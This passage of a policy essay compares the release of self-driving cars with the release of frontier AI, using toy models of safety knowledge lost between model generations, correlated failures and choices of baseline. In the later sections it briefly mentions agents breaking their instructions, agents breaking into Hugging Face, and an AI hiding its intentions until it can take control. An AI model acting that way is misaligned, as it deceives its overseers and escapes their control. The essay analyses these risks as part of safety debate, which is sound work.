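Self-driving software also changes over time. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, first used many specialized models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for detecting when a light turned green. It gradually moved to fewer, larger models. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are going further, with single networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo has tried such networks too, but won't rely on them alone for safety reasons.

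The software's task has remained driving throughout these changes, and crashes per mile still measure how well it drives. But a new frontier model can have new abilities, so some of what developers learned from its predecessor may not apply.

The toy vehicle model can include this loss. In the original version, the cars go from 10 to 90 percent safer than human drivers in 15 years. Suppose instead that a new driving system replaces the old one every five years and keeps only half of the safety its predecessor gained on the road. The cars still improve at the same pace between replacements, but they never reach 90 percent. They eventually fluctuate between about 37 and 63 percent safer than human drivers.

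| Toy vehicle model | Release now | Release in year 20 | Advantage of releasing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned safety lost | 840,000 lives saved | 432,000 | 408,000 |
| Half lost every five years, early release only | 468,000 | 432,000 | 36,000 |
| Half lost every five years, both policies | 468,000 | 264,000 | just over 200,000 |

If safety from laboratory research lasts but safety learned on the road does not, early release loses most of its advantage (second row). If cars released in year 20 have the same problem, early release keeps about half of its advantage (third row). It still does better because even a newly replaced system is safer than a human driver, and early release puts more of these cars on the road.

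Frontier AI may not have that protection, because each new model can also be more dangerous than the last. Suppose that the danger before any safety work doubles with each new model, and that developers learn enough from each model to halve it. If all of this knowledge carries over, the fifth successor is as dangerous as the first model was. If only half of the accumulated halvings carry over to each new model, the fifth successor is about eight times as dangerous as the first. If four fifths carry over, it is three times as dangerous.

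Gan adds this kind of loss to his model of frontier AI. If capability rises by ΔF, the fraction of old safety knowledge that still works is

e^(−d × ΔF),

where d sets how quickly knowledge becomes obsolete. With d = 0, everything carries over. With d = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, half of what researchers learn at the first level of capability still works at the last.

When all knowledge carries over, pausing for a year at the start and moving the compute for capability research to safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. When half carries over, the same pause lowers it only to about 31 percent. Losing knowledge also lengthens the initial pause needed to keep the later models under the ceiling on monthly risk, from 17.2 months to 35.5, even if safety research becomes three times as productive along the way.

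This loss favors studying each new model after developers have built it and before many people use it, as Bostrom recommends. It doesn't by itself favor waiting, because it weakens early laboratory research as well as learning from deployment.

### How little harmless use can show

A fleet's safe miles are good evidence about its rate of ordinary crashes because those crashes are mostly separate events. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot if each conversation had its own small chance of causing a disaster. After a billion harmless conversations, we could be 95 percent confident that the chance per conversation was below about three in a billion.

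The calculation doesn't hold if a single event would make every copy of the model fail at once. That event might be the discovery of a new way around the safeguards, or a situation in which many agents can gain something by breaking their instructions. A billion conversations before that event reveal little about what happens after it.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has such a flaw, and a flawed model has a 20 percent chance each year of meeting the trigger. After a year without trouble, the probability of a flaw falls only to about 8 percent, whether people used the model a thousand times or a trillion times. Five years without trouble would lower it to about 3.5 percent, but by then developers would probably have replaced the model several times.

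More use helps if it makes the trigger more likely to appear while the damage is still limited. A thousand companies using a model in different ways may find a fault that one company would miss. The number of conversations is therefore a poor measure of how much people have learned. It would be more useful to know how many different situations the model has faced, and whether any gave it both a reason and an opportunity to do serious harm.

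Cars can also fail together. When a power outage in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights, Waymo's cars treated intersections as four-way stops and some came to a halt, and the company then suspended service. Years of ordinary driving would have given little evidence about how the cars would handle that outage, but they could stop without causing a disaster.

### Which alternative to compare with

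The toy vehicle model compares self-driving cars with human drivers, whose road deaths the government counts every year. A different baseline would change the conclusion. Over a distance in which human drivers cause 100 deaths, cars that are 10 percent safer cause 90, so replacing human drivers with them would save 10 lives. But if they replaced a rival's cars that were already 90 percent safer than humans, and so caused 10 deaths, they would cause 80 more deaths.

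A frontier model has several plausible baselines. Suppose cyberattacks on hospitals would kill the following numbers of people each year:

| AI in use | Deaths a year |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 |
| The developer's previous model | 900 |
| The developer's new model | 940 |
| A rival's new model, with weaker safeguards | 980 |

The new model saves 60 lives compared with no AI and 40 compared with the rival's model, but it results in 40 more deaths than the previous model. A developer could cite either of the first two comparisons to defend the release, and a critic could cite the third to oppose it.

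The right comparison depends on what would happen if the decision-maker chose differently. A government that can hold back both companies should compare the new model with the previous one. A developer that can't stop its rival should include the rival's model in the comparison, but only from the date customers and attackers could get it. If that date is six months away, deaths over the next year would average 940 with or without the developer's release.

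*Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that the rival's model also has to provide the particular ability in question. A model that finds software flaws, for example, may be no help in installing patches or breaking into a network by itself.

### Where the comparison works well

The vehicle model fits narrow medical uses of AI better than it fits AI as a whole, and in one respect better than it fits vehicles. Suppose radiologists miss 10 of every 100 tumors in scans and an AI misses 8. In a health system with 10,000 such tumors a year, the harm from delay is easy to calculate, because each year without the AI would mean 200 more missed tumors.

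Missed tumors are also much more common than fatal crashes. A randomized trial with about 3,200 tumors in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This health system would see that many in about eight months, though some missed tumors would take longer to show up. Measuring a car fleet's death rate precisely takes billions of miles.

During the trial, the group without the AI would have about 64 more missed tumors than it would with the AI. But if the AI turned out to miss 15 in 100, it would add 160 missed tumors in the trial, compared with 500 every year if the whole system had adopted it untested. The trial is worth running unless the hospital is already quite confident in the AI. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier considers the argument that people die when driverless cars are delayed, and the reply that the same reasoning would justify skipping a cancer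 drug's trial, since people die of cancer while it runs. He finds both arguments compelling.

The hospital can stop using the AI if it performs badly, and its errors affect only the patients whose scans it reads. But if the tool runs on a general-purpose model, good results with scans don't show whether the public should have access to that model. Each new version would also need another test, because a version that performs better overall may not read scans as well as the last one.

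Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues for treating AI as a whole more like earlier technologies. It recommends policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient to catastrophes. If AI proves to be a normal technology, with downsides such as inequality, the paper argues that drastic measures based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would do much more harm than good. This resembles RAND's argument that excessive caution has victims too.

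Lee (2024), in *What the AI safety movement can learn from the self-driving industry*, argues that a safety debate has to be specific to be productive. He begins with a 2016 survey that asked whether a self-driving car could swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle. The crashes that ended Uber's and Cruise's programs involved no such choice. That supports Lee's advice, but it is also a reason to doubt that people can predict which of AI's failures will matter.

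### The same comparison as an argument for caution

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, the automation expert Cummings, fresh from a stint at the American highway safety agency, draws lessons for AI in general. She urged a Senate committee in 2016 to regulate AI in vehicles, and she links the technology to at least 25 deaths since then. She calls the lack of technical understanding in industry and government appalling. We can't tell from the death count alone whether the vehicles were more dangerous than human drivers, because it doesn't include how far they drove. But poor technical understanding would be a problem for any policy that relies on learning from deployment, since somebody has to interpret the failures correctly.

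A column in Semafor compares Waymo with general-purpose AI agents. It attributes Waymo's slow expansion to Google's understanding that a single death could shut the service down, and cites RAND's report as the opposing view. The column argues that agents also need to become predictable, which may require new breakthroughs in understanding how neural networks work. It gives the example of an agent that buys a ticket to Istanbul instead of Miami. This example supports RAND's view better, because the traveler can usually notice and survive the mistake, and the developer can use it to improve the agent. An agent that attacks another company's computers would be a stronger reason for caution.

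### The case against the comparison

The clearest objection comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants self-driving cars to spread much faster. In *Advancements in Self Driving Cars*, he defended Waymo's response to the San Francisco power outage. Holly Elmore accused him of missing the point, which she said was everything that could go wrong with self-driving cars but hadn't yet.

Mowshowitz replied that society could recover even if every Waymo suddenly accelerated and crashed. Regulators could also list the ways cars might fail and require the company to plan for each. He thinks an AI with general abilities at or above human level is different because its first serious failure could kill everyone or put the AI permanently beyond human control. People would have to prevent that failure without having seen one like it, possibly against a more intelligent opponent. He worries that comparing such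 an AI with cars weakens the argument for AI safety.

The toy model supports his claim about the size of the harm. If each of the roughly 3,000 cars in Waymo's school-bus recall had killed one person, the deaths would have been less than 1 percent of the 408,000 lives that early release saves in the model. His claim that the first serious failure may be final is harder to test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did serious but recoverable damage, and OpenAI used the attack to improve its monitoring. Developers will have more such chances to learn if failures keep growing gradually, but the smaller failures may never appear if an AI can hide its intentions until it can take control.

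*AI as Normal Technology* doesn't fully contradict Mowshowitz. It describes a future with much more advanced AI than existed when it was written, but it treats the period after that, which worries him most, as unknown.
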